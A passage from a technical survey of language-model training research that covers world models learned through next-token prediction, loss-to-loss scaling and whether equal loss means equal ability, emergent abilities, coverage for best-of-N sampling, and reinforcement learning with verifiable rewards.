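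The theorem needs strong assumptions. The inputs to the two networks must be invertible linear transformations of each other, so neither can contain information the other lacks. A picture and its caption don't meet this condition, because most captions leave out nearly everything in the picture. The noise in the answers must be independent of the input, and both networks must reach the exact minimum of the combined objective as the step size approaches zero. If a model's remaining errors depend on the input, the proof fails. Ziyin and Chuang say their argument suggests at least six ways to break the alignment.

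The theorem doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues, because two networks trained by gradient descent could converge on the same disorderly structure. Agreement between networks also doesn't prove that they have learned the process behind their data. If every network used the background to tell cows from camels, their representations might agree very well.

### When prediction recovers the process

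The variety of the training data seems to matter most. Li and colleagues also trained Othello-GPT on about 112,000 games by expert players, and this version's top move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. In the 2024 tests by Vafa and colleagues, it usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, and it failed as soon as they forced it to make unexpected moves. The version trained on random games passed both tests. Expert games leave out most positions, just as the shortest routes leave out most turns, so a model can predict those games well without knowing what happens elsewhere. As with the taxi routes, though, there was also far more random data.

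A model may also fail to learn the full state of the world when the next token doesn't depend on all of it. Two Othello boards can have different discs but the same legal moves, so a model doesn't need to tell them apart to predict the next move. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to write out the board. Even when the models got the board wrong, its legal moves were often exactly those of the true board. The researchers also trained models on a marker moving along a line, and had them learn an arbitrary label for each position from a few examples. The models' labels tracked position well when there were two positions, but less well as the number rose to five.

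Vafa and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on heuristics for predicting legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations, but the model also had an accurate map. The grouping even made the model more reliable, because when it predicted a turn for the wrong intersection, that turn was often legal at the right one. A model can therefore group states by their legal moves and still represent the full state.

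If a model can predict its data more easily without learning the process behind it, training may settle on the easier method, as it did with the ellipses and the Clever Hans cheat. How easy each method is depends on the process itself, how the data is encoded, what context the model can see and the training objective.

These results apply only in part to large language models. Unlike ordinary text, the artificial worlds mostly have a fixed set of states and exact rules. A large model's training text also includes physics textbooks, so the model doesn't have to discover gravity from a list of positions. A model that can write out its reasoning before answering a path-star puzzle could try each arm in turn, which the small models had no chance to do.

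Vafa and colleagues tested some large models in 2024, using puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each, so its compression score was only 0.21. GPT-4 is now several generations old. The taxi model's low compression score turned out to be compatible with an accurate internal map, so GPT-4's score is better evidence of inconsistent behaviour than of missing knowledge.

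Results from small models carry over to large ones best as evidence of what is possible. Othello-GPT refutes the claim that next-token prediction can only produce surface statistics, while the path-star task shows that it doesn't always find a simple solution. To learn which of the two happened for a particular ability of a large model, researchers have to test that ability on unfamiliar cases or examine the network.

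## Whether models with the same loss have the same abilities

Developers can measure a model's loss on held-out text quickly and with little compute, but testing its abilities takes many benchmarks, each of which covers only a few abilities. If models with the same loss always had the same abilities, developers could skip much of this testing and choose between two designs by comparing losses. Reizinger and colleagues' altered predictor proves that equal losses don't guarantee equal abilities, but researchers still have to measure how often ordinary training produces models with equal losses but different abilities.

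### From one loss to another

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. For each checkpoint they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to test questions. The tests covered everyday common sense, school science, and exam questions from many subjects (a benchmark called MMLU). For any one training set-up, the results lay close to a curve of the form

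loss on answers ≈ K · (loss on text − E₁)^κ + E₂

Here E₁ is an estimate of the lowest loss that models trained on these data could reach on the text, and E₂ is the corresponding estimate for the answers. The constants K and κ determine the curve's shape. If κ is 1, halving the gap between a model's loss on the text and E₁ also halves the gap between its loss on the answers and E₂. Researchers call this kind of relation a loss-to-loss scaling law.

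The researchers then changed one feature of the set-up at a time and trained new models. Changing the training text moved the models to a clearly different curve. Changing the tokenizer or architecture usually moved them only slightly, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings made almost no difference. The architecture result is the most surprising, because the comparison included Llama, a Transformer, and Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training.

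| Training text | Network | Loss on held-out text from the same source | Average loss on five kinds of text | Average loss on correct answers in five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

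Two networks trained on the same text differ by at most 0.16 in the last column. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have almost the same average loss on text, but they differ by 0.87 on the answers. Most of this difference comes from MMLU, where their losses are 2.14 and 5.04. One would expect FineWeb-Edu to help there, because it consists of web pages selected for their educational value. Different architectures trained on the same text match less closely on individual tests. On the easier science questions, for example, the FineWeb-Edu models have losses of 5.27 and 5.73.

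A model's loss on the correct answers can fall without the model answering more questions correctly. Mamba never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, even though its loss there followed the curve. This can happen when a model raises the probabilities of right and wrong answers together. Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises from 1 to 5 per cent while the probability of a wrong answer rises from 2 to 10 per cent. The loss on the correct answer falls by 2.3 bits, but the wrong answer is still more probable.

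Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, draw a stronger conclusion from these measurements. They propose that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever they have the same perplexity, and call this the perplexity-capability correspondence. They need it because they want to answer questions about large models by training small ones, starting at 4 million parameters. Models that small fail most tests, so their loss is often the only useful thing to measure. But they mostly assume the correspondence, and cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues as the evidence. That evidence mainly concerns the loss on correct answers, so it does not quite show that the models can do the same things.

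### Different ways to lower the loss

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. To study what developers should do when they run out of new text, they trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. They trained some models on each document once, some on the same documents up to 64 times, and some on documents plus paraphrases, in which another model had recast the documents as tables or lists of questions.

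All of these models fell on a single curve when the researchers plotted average accuracy on five tests against the loss on held-out text. They also fell on a single curve for a second group of tests, in mathematics, trivia and programming. Models of this size get almost every answer in that group wrong, so the researchers measured the loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy. They conclude that the held-out loss predicts a model's abilities regardless of how the model reached that loss. The paraphrases make this a slightly harder test than repeating the data would, because they changed the form of the text. However, all the text came from one collection, and averages over several tests can hide differences on individual tests.

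Lowering the loss by combining models also seems to improve test scores. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained several networks on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions. This lowered the loss below what they estimated a single network of any size could reach with their best training recipe. The best combination scored 9 per cent higher on three standard tests than the best single model trained in the usual way.

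The link between loss and ability is harder to see when the losses are close together. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), seven models trained on varied versions of the same text all scored higher on tests than a baseline model, which averaged 41.0 per cent, but the model with the lowest loss came second. Among these 150-million-parameter models, a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only 1 or 2 percentage points of accuracy.

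Chance alone can produce differences of that size. If a model has a 42 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two optimizers on a model with 130 million parameters and found that a gap of 0.017 in the loss brought no advantage on seven tests. At the rate in the other experiment, that gap would correspond to a difference of about half a point, which the comparison was unlikely to detect.

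### When the training data differ

Developers often want to compare models that different companies have trained on different text. In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), Ge, Xing and colleagues examined more than 50 openly available models, including several generations of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They measured the loss per character because the models used different tokenizers. Models with the same loss could score quite differently on MMLU and on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems. They also trained two series of models with the same architecture on different proportions of web pages, code and mathematics. Given the same amount of computation, the two series scored differently on BBH and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description. This agrees with the finding that training data determines which curve a model follows.

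The comparison also depends on which text is used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured the loss on C4, models with the same loss scored about the same on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the ending of a story, whichever collection they were trained on. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at the same loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code, and training on code lowers a model's loss on code but doesn't help it choose the ending of a story. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which training collection looked better.

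To bring the loss closer to the test scores, Ge and colleagues give each token a weight according to how much it reveals about a particular ability:

score = −(1/N) · Σ w · log q(token | all tokens before it)

N is the number of characters, and if every weight w is 1, the score is the ordinary loss per character. The researchers trained a language model with an extra output layer to produce weights that make the score predict benchmark results. They fitted the weights using smaller models and tested the predictions on larger ones. The mean squared error was around 0.001, which means predictions were typically off by about 3 percentage points. This suggests that ordinary text contains much of the information needed to predict the benchmarks, but that averaging all tokens equally obscures it. Finding the weights still requires running the benchmarks on many models, and each ability needs its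 own set of weights.

### Exceptions with the same data

The most serious counterexamples come from models trained on identical text. Many recent language models use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Adding experts gives a model more parameters without increasing the computation per token.

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of which were mathematics. As the number of experts grew, the loss fell on both the training text and held-out text, and accuracy rose on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the loss on the correct answers fell with more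 experts at first, but then rose. Among models with the same training loss, those that sent each token through more experts were better at mathematics.

A plausible explanation is that additional experts give a model more room for facts, which lowers the average loss, but don't let it do more calculation on each token. Nakamura and colleagues also found that further training with reinforcement learning and more computation when answering didn't remove the difference. Changing the learning rate or the initial parameters had a similar effect on mathematics. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that optimizer settings hardly mattered, but their tests included no mathematical word problems of this kind, so the two results are compatible.

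*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) also studied mixtures of experts and found that pre-training loss was closely related to test results whatever share of the experts was active, including on questions about world knowledge. This agrees with Nakamura and colleagues' results for general knowledge. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) found another exception when comparing very deep networks trained on the same 250 billion tokens. At one learning rate, the standard design had a slightly lower training loss than a new design called Keel, but Keel did better on the tests.

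When conventional networks have the same loss, training them on the same data therefore removes most of the difference between their scores on tests of knowledge and common sense, especially when researchers average over several tests. It removes less of the difference in mathematical reasoning, or when one network can store many more facts than another that uses the same computation per token. A developer can reasonably use the loss to choose between two tokenizers, but should test mathematics directly before doubling the number of experts.

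### Molecules and brain signals

The mismatch can be larger in models of other kinds of data. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in missing characters in molecules written as strings, where the characters stand for atoms and bonds. They then used the models to predict 36 properties, such as whether a molecule acts against HIV, either by fine-tuning the whole model or by training only a linear classifier on its internal activations.

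Larger models had a lower loss and usually predicted the properties better. Longer training helped less. A model with 4.9 million parameters went through its training data four times, and its loss on held-out molecules kept falling, but its performance after fine-tuning soon levelled off. For 26 of the 36 properties, checkpoints with a lower loss tended to do worse with the linear classifier. On average, the best checkpoints came before the model had seen all of the data once.

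Memorisation can't easily explain this, because the loss also fell for molecules outside the training data, including those in the property tests. The model was getting better at predicting missing characters, but Sagawa and Kojima suggest that it became too specialised in that task. Many missing characters probably follow from the rules for writing molecules, and a model can learn those rules thoroughly without learning what a molecule does in the body.

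*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) reports a similar result for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The models learned to predict codes representing hidden stretches of the signal. The researchers then fine-tuned them for 23 tasks, such as recognising sleep stages, emotions and imagined movements. One model, Atom-L, had 46 million parameters and trained on almost 50,000 hours of recordings. Between its 29th and 49th rounds of training, its loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, but its average accuracy after fine-tuning also fell, from 59.05 to 57.07 per cent.

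The researchers chose the earlier checkpoint because it had the highest score, so some decline afterwards was to be expected. But another model lost about two points while its loss fell, and it did worse on 16 of the 23 tasks, so one or two tests probably don't explain the decline. A third model's loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949 while its accuracy with a simple classifier fell from 52.98 to 51.71 per cent. These losses are from pre-training itself, and up to 50 rounds of training give a model many chances to memorise recordings, so this evidence is less clear than the evidence from molecules.

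Both studies show that a model's loss can fall without the model improving, even when the data stay the same. They are weaker evidence about language models, which practise many of their later tasks during pre-training because ordinary text contains questions and their answers. A string of atoms doesn't include the words "active against HIV", and a brain recording doesn't include the name of an emotion, so the models in these studies need an additional component and labelled examples before anyone can test them. Fine-tuning a language model is more similar to this, and *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that language models with similar pre-training losses can differ after fine-tuning.

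### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Even if equal losses always meant equal abilities, developers might not know which abilities a lower loss would bring. In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models perform no better than chance on the relevant tasks up to a certain size, and far better beyond it. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. The loss of the same models fell smoothly with size and showed no sign of these jumps in performance.

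Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the metric might be creating the jumps. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer, and the jumps disappeared with metrics that gave partial credit or used the model's probabilities.

A calculation shows how this works. Suppose a task has only one acceptable answer, T tokens long, and the model has the same probability e of getting each token wrong. If it generates its answer by picking tokens according to their probabilities, then

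probability of a correct answer = (1 − e)^T = 2^(−T · L)

where L is the loss per answer token in bits. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the same idea for tasks with several steps, raising the score on one step to the power of the number of steps. In the table, each row halves the error per token.

| Error per token | Loss per answer token (bits) | Success with 50 tokens | Success with 200 tokens |
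|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.252 | 0.02% | 0% |
| 8% | 0.120 | 1.5% | 0% |
| 4% | 0.059 | 13% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 0.029 | 36% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 0.014 | 61% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 0.007 | 78% | 37% |

The loss roughly halves from row to row, with no sudden jump. On a test with 50-token answers, the first two models would seem to have no ability, while the fifth would succeed more than half the time. With 200-token answers, the same rise comes two halvings of the loss later. If the test counted correct tokens instead, the scores would rise gradually from 84 to 99.5 per cent.

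The reply corrected a mistake, because a sudden rise on a chart doesn't prove that anything sudden happened in the model. But the rise can still matter. A program in which 96 per cent of the tokens are correct probably won't run, so a programmer could do useful work with a model at the level of the fifth row but not with one at the level of the third. Forecasting is also harder than the calculation suggests. The calculation requires the loss on the answers themselves, whereas developers usually know the average loss on a large body of text, and the relation between the two differs from task to task.

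### Predicting when an ability appears

In 2024 Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. Models with the same loss tended to have the same scores, even if one was larger and the other had trained for longer. On some tasks, scores stayed close to chance until the loss fell below a threshold. This helped explain why an ability could appear at different model sizes, since a smaller model trained on more data can reach the same loss. But while scores stay at chance, researchers can't tell from them whether the threshold is close or far off, and have to train a model that crosses it to find out.

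*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) had more success predicting average performance over many tasks, by fitting a formula that relates it to the loss. It left the prediction of individual tasks to future work. Lourie, Hu and Cho examined the study's 46 tasks one by one and found that only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no trend.

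The 39 per cent figure describes one set of models and tests, though people have often quoted it as a verdict on scaling laws in general. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in the original study, but another group, using a different number of answer choices, found that its models improved steadily. On BoolQ, that group's models showed no trend only because their losses were too similar.

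Lourie's later paper accepts the count but still relies on the correspondence between perplexity and capability. The two are consistent because every model could gain an ability at the same loss even if nobody could predict that loss.

More recent experiments raise a problem for both the metric explanation and the idea of a fixed threshold. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting point. One task was to continue a repeated sequence by predicting 9 after the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. Some of the smaller models learned this early, some late and some never. All ten models learned it at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models learned it sooner on average.

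This task has a one-token answer, so the multiplication in the table can't explain a jump. Baherwani and colleagues also plotted the probability of the correct token, a smooth metric of the kind that was supposed to make jumps disappear. This probability stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two checkpoints. Checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart, so the rise may have been gradual on a finer scale, but it was short compared with the 143,000 steps of training.

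The cause seems to lie in the attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine which earlier tokens influence a prediction. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the sequence. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and another on the token to copy. Imposing the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint on the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. This is strong evidence that the earlier model already had most of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns.

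Training runs that differ only in their starting point usually end with nearly the same average loss. If that was true here, some of these small models had the same data, the same size and almost the same loss, but different abilities. This would fit the quantization model, in which gaining one rare skill hardly changes the average loss. The correspondence between loss and abilities then holds for typical runs and for averages over many abilities. For a particular ability, it becomes more reliable as models grow and nearly all runs acquire that ability.

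A network's internals may predict when an ability will appear better than its loss does. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed 30 small Transformers with identical settings as they learned to continue repeated patterns. The best earlier method predicted the same time for all of them. The researchers instead tracked when each model formed an attention head that attends to the previous token. The models formed these heads in almost the same order as they gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977). The warning typically came 975 steps before the ability appeared, about 15 per cent of the training run.

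The method depends on knowing how the ability works. In an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the same signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the researchers had made the ability impossible to learn. A rule that combined several signs of the mechanism gave no false alarms, but researchers don't have such a rule for most of what large models can do.

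The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable new abilities are. In one of its examples, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Rewording a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters or its loss on held-out text, so the same model with the same loss could fail or succeed depending on the prompt.

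## What the pre-training loss does not say about later training

Before releasing a pre-trained model, developers usually fine-tune it and train it with reinforcement learning. Two models with nearly the same pre-training loss can respond very differently to this training. The results of fine-tuning depend on how a model computes its predictions as well as on the predictions themselves, as in the earlier example of the model that multiplies its input by u and then by v. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so it often depends on answers the model gives rarely. The pre-training loss tells us little about those answers because it is an average over every token of ordinary text.

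### Weight decay

Weight decay is a training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step:

new value = value after the gradient step − step size × λ × old value

Developers commonly set λ to 0.1. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* compares models trained with different values of λ and then fine-tuned on the same tasks. "Plasticity" here means how well a model learns from further training. The table shows three versions of OLMo-2 1B, each trained on 210 billion tokens.

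| λ | Loss on held-out text | Average accuracy on five tests before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% |

The usual setting is the best by these numbers. Raising λ to 1.0 increased perplexity by about 10 per cent and lowered scores on tests of common sense and school science by five points. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on six sets of worked reasoning problems, in subjects from mathematics to medicine. After this training, both models with a higher loss did noticeably better than the one with the lowest loss, and λ = 0.3 gave the best results.

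The model with λ = 0.1 came from an earlier project, so some other difference between the runs may have contributed. But the researchers trained all of their Llama-2 models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters themselves, and some of these with a lower loss also did worse after fine-tuning than models with a higher loss. In four groups of models trained on less text, about 20 tokens per parameter, the models pre-trained with λ = 1.0 did best after fine-tuning. In three of these groups, a λ of 0.5 or 0.6 gave the lowest pre-training loss.

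In models trained with higher weight decay, linear probes could more easily extract the topic and sentiment of a text from the activations, and the gap between training loss and held-out loss was smaller. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can build on such orderly representations instead of creating them, but they acknowledge that they found only a correlation. They did not test reinforcement learning or models above 4 billion parameters, and they think a lower loss may matter more than plasticity for very large models that train for longer. A lower pre-training loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning, so it is useful evidence, but it isn't enough to choose between models whose losses are close.

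### Coverage

A base model that usually gets a problem wrong may still get it right occasionally. Best-of-N sampling takes advantage of this by having the model write N answers and letting a checker pick the best one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, work out what a model needs for this to succeed. They draw a response from the data distribution and compare its true probability with the probability the model gives it:

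Cov_N = probability that (true probability of the response ÷ model's probability) is at least N

They call this the coverage profile. It measures the share of responses to which the model assigns too little probability, so a lower value is better. If a good response has a true probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.005, the ratio is 100, and the model needs on the order of 100 attempts to produce it. Chen and colleagues prove that a low Cov_N is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, provided the data contain good responses.

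The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so two models with the same divergence can distribute their errors differently. Suppose every response in the data is correct and every other response is wrong. One model gives each correct response 1/32 of its true probability, so its divergence is 5 bits on every prompt. Another is perfect on 95 per cent of prompts, but on the rest it gives each correct response 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of its true probability. Its divergence is 100 bits on those prompts and zero on the others, which also averages 5 bits. The two models' chances of producing at least one correct response are as follows.

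| Attempts | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated on 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 95% |
| 64 | 87% | 95% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 95% |

The KL divergence gives no reason to prefer either model. The one with concentrated errors is the better choice for someone who wants an immediate answer, but anyone who plans to train the model by rewarding its successes might prefer the other, because it will succeed some of the time on every prompt.

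A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage. With the divergence in natural logarithms and added up over a whole response, Chen and colleagues show that

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1 + 1/N)

But the divergence usually grows with the length of the response, so the guarantee soon becomes useless. An excess loss of 0.25 per token, the earlier estimate for a model with 70 billion parameters, adds up to 25 over 100 tokens. To guarantee that the model misses no more than 10 per cent of responses, the formula would require about 10¹⁰⁹ attempts.

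Real models can do far better than this because their errors may be concentrated on a few prompts. A longer response to one of those prompts contains more bad predictions, which raises the KL divergence, but it still counts as one missed response. At the extreme, a model gives zero probability to a kind of response that never appeared in its training data. The KL divergence is then infinite, but if only one response in 10,000 is of that kind, the model misses 0.01 per cent of responses.

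Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with small Transformers that had to find paths through graphs arranged in layers. In 94 per cent of the graphs, only one path led to the goal. In another 5 per cent, half of the layers offered two usable nodes, and the rule for choosing between them was too difficult for the model to learn from its data. A model that guesses loses one bit at each of these choices. Averaged over all graphs, guessing adds 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 bits to the KL divergence with 8, 16 and 24 layers, while the share of difficult graphs stays at 5 per cent. In the experiment, the KL divergence did grow in proportion to the number of layers, and coverage ended at the same level in all three cases.

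Chen and colleagues also prove that training on the cross-entropy loss tends to produce good coverage. Suppose a model gives a fraction c of the n training responses less than 1/N of their true probability. Each of these responses adds at least log N to the model's total loss, compared with the true distribution. To have the lowest training loss, the model would have to offset about c · n · log N elsewhere by fitting accidents of the sample. How much it can gain that way depends on how flexible the model is, not directly on how long the responses are. The proof assumes that the best possible model matches the data exactly and that training finds the model with the lowest loss. For a simple type of model, they show that ordinary gradient descent can do worse on long responses, and that limiting the size of each update corrects this.

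In another of their experiments, a lower loss did not always mean better coverage. The graphs came from two classes, which made up 90 and 10 per cent of the data and followed opposite rules for choosing a path. The model could in principle work out the class from the graph, but this was too hard to learn during fine-tuning. A model that can't tell the classes apart gets the lowest loss by giving the two paths probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Its KL divergence is then 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if it gives each path 0.5. But with eight attempts per graph, it finds the correct path only 95.7 per cent of the time, compared with 99.6 per cent if it gives each path 0.5. In the training run, the KL divergence fell throughout, while coverage improved at first and then got worse. The best checkpoint for later training came from the middle of the run.

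Coverage is harder to measure than the loss because nobody knows the true probabilities of ordinary text. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints. It compares each checkpoint with every other and counts the held-out responses to which the other assigns at least N times as much probability. It then selects the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the experiment with two classes, this method chose better checkpoints than selecting by loss did. The definition of coverage may be too strict for mathematics, where a model needs only the right answer and can reach it by different steps from those in the data. Best-of-N sampling requires coverage, but researchers don't know the minimum that reinforcement learning requires.

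### One score for a whole answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems for which a program can check the result, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the usual reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. In the most common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer receives an "advantage":

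advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for an answer with a negative one. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

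Coverage therefore matters here too. If each answer to a problem has a 10 per cent chance of being correct, 81 per cent of groups of 16 answers contain at least one correct answer, compared with fewer than 2 per cent if the chance is 0.1 per cent. Two base models could differ this much on a type of problem that is rare in ordinary text and still have almost the same pre-training loss.

McGoldrick (2026) points out in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* that pre-training makes a token more probable because somebody wrote it, while reinforcement learning makes a token more probable because the model wrote it in an answer that earned a high reward.

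### Bits per token and bits per answer

A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is, and less if the result is easy to predict. If a model succeeds 1 per cent of the time, its score carries 0.08 bits on average. Text contains far more information. At a loss of 1.86, the earlier estimate for a large model, 10,000 tokens of text take about 27,000 bits to encode. Most of this is entropy, which no model can learn to predict, but the excess loss is still about 3,600 bits.

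Right-or-wrong scores provide little information in total, even in very large training runs. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that developers now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. His example is Reflection AI's model Beam, which made more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks. If each attempt earned one such score, 100 million attempts would provide at most 12.5 megabytes of information.

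Toby Ord and Dwarkesh Patel have argued on such grounds that reinforcement learning is very inefficient. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, used to agree. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he explains that he was puzzled by how quickly it works. Reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or thousand steps. Sometimes ten steps bring a clear improvement, while ten steps of pre-training achieve almost nothing.

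Fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers usually works less well than training it with a reward. Millidge concludes that the difference comes from the objective, not the training data. Fine-tuning gives the model a loss on every token, but most tokens in a long answer have little to do with whether it succeeds. Most of the information in that loss therefore concerns wording and other incidental details, and the resulting updates are noise for someone who only wants the task done. The reward supplies much less information, but all of it concerns success.

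He compares this to reducing the step size late in pre-training, which makes the updates less noisy and the loss drop quickly. That improvement spreads over everything in the text. Reinforcement learning concentrates a similar improvement on a few tasks, which would explain why models trained this way can be excellent at some things and mediocre at others.

*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Bouyarmane, 2026) supports the idea that few tokens matter. In its experiments, a stronger model could correct every token that a weaker one wrote, but training the weaker model on only one or two tokens per answer, about 0.05 per cent of the total, usually worked at least as well as training on all of them.

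But a single reward is noisier than Millidge's argument suggests. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a correct answer also reinforces any pointless or mistaken steps it contains. Only averaging over many answers can separate these steps from the useful ones. Millidge concedes that the signal may vary a lot between attempts, and that attempts often fail for silly reasons, such as leaving out the box around the final answer. He also assumes that the reward describes the goal perfectly, and he calls his argument speculative.

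His explanation also implies that a small amount of information can improve a model that is already close to succeeding but can't teach a model English from scratch. This is why developers now often add "mid-training" on text that resembles the later tasks, so that the model succeeds often enough for the rewards to be useful. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, several sources suggest that this kind of reinforcement learning became practical only with the stronger base models available from about 2024.

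Developers can also try to get more from each attempt by training a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. Sutskever gives the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once that something went wrong. Millidge writes that value functions have performed poorly with language models. However, *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found in more than 1,200 training runs that PPO, an older method that trains a value function, generally did better than GRPO when each update used few attempts. GRPO caught up as the number of attempts grew, though it needed more of them on complex tasks. Averaging over many attempts seems to be a substitute for judging each one more carefully.

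### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the dispute over new abilities

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which it trained from a base model by reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes DeepSeek's two rewards for tasks such as mathematics and code, one for a correct final answer and one for using the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning that led to the answer, but the model learned to check its own work and reconsider earlier steps. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero to help start the training of its main model, R1, which went through several rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

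In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether a simple score could create new abilities, as R1-Zero had seemed to show. They gave base models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with verifiable rewards solved more problems with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them. The Decoder quotes the lead author, Yang Yue, as writing that such training "doesn't enable the model to solve problems that the base model can't solve".

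Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the chance to 90 per cent on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

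Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models reach some of their right answers by spurious guesses, and that training promotes correct reasoning instead. They also found in experiments that training could extend the range of problems a model solves. The objection about guesses matters for tests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who picked numbers at random, with 256 attempts at each problem, would solve 23 per cent of the problems at least once. Models don't guess that blindly, but a correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones is weak evidence that a model can reason.

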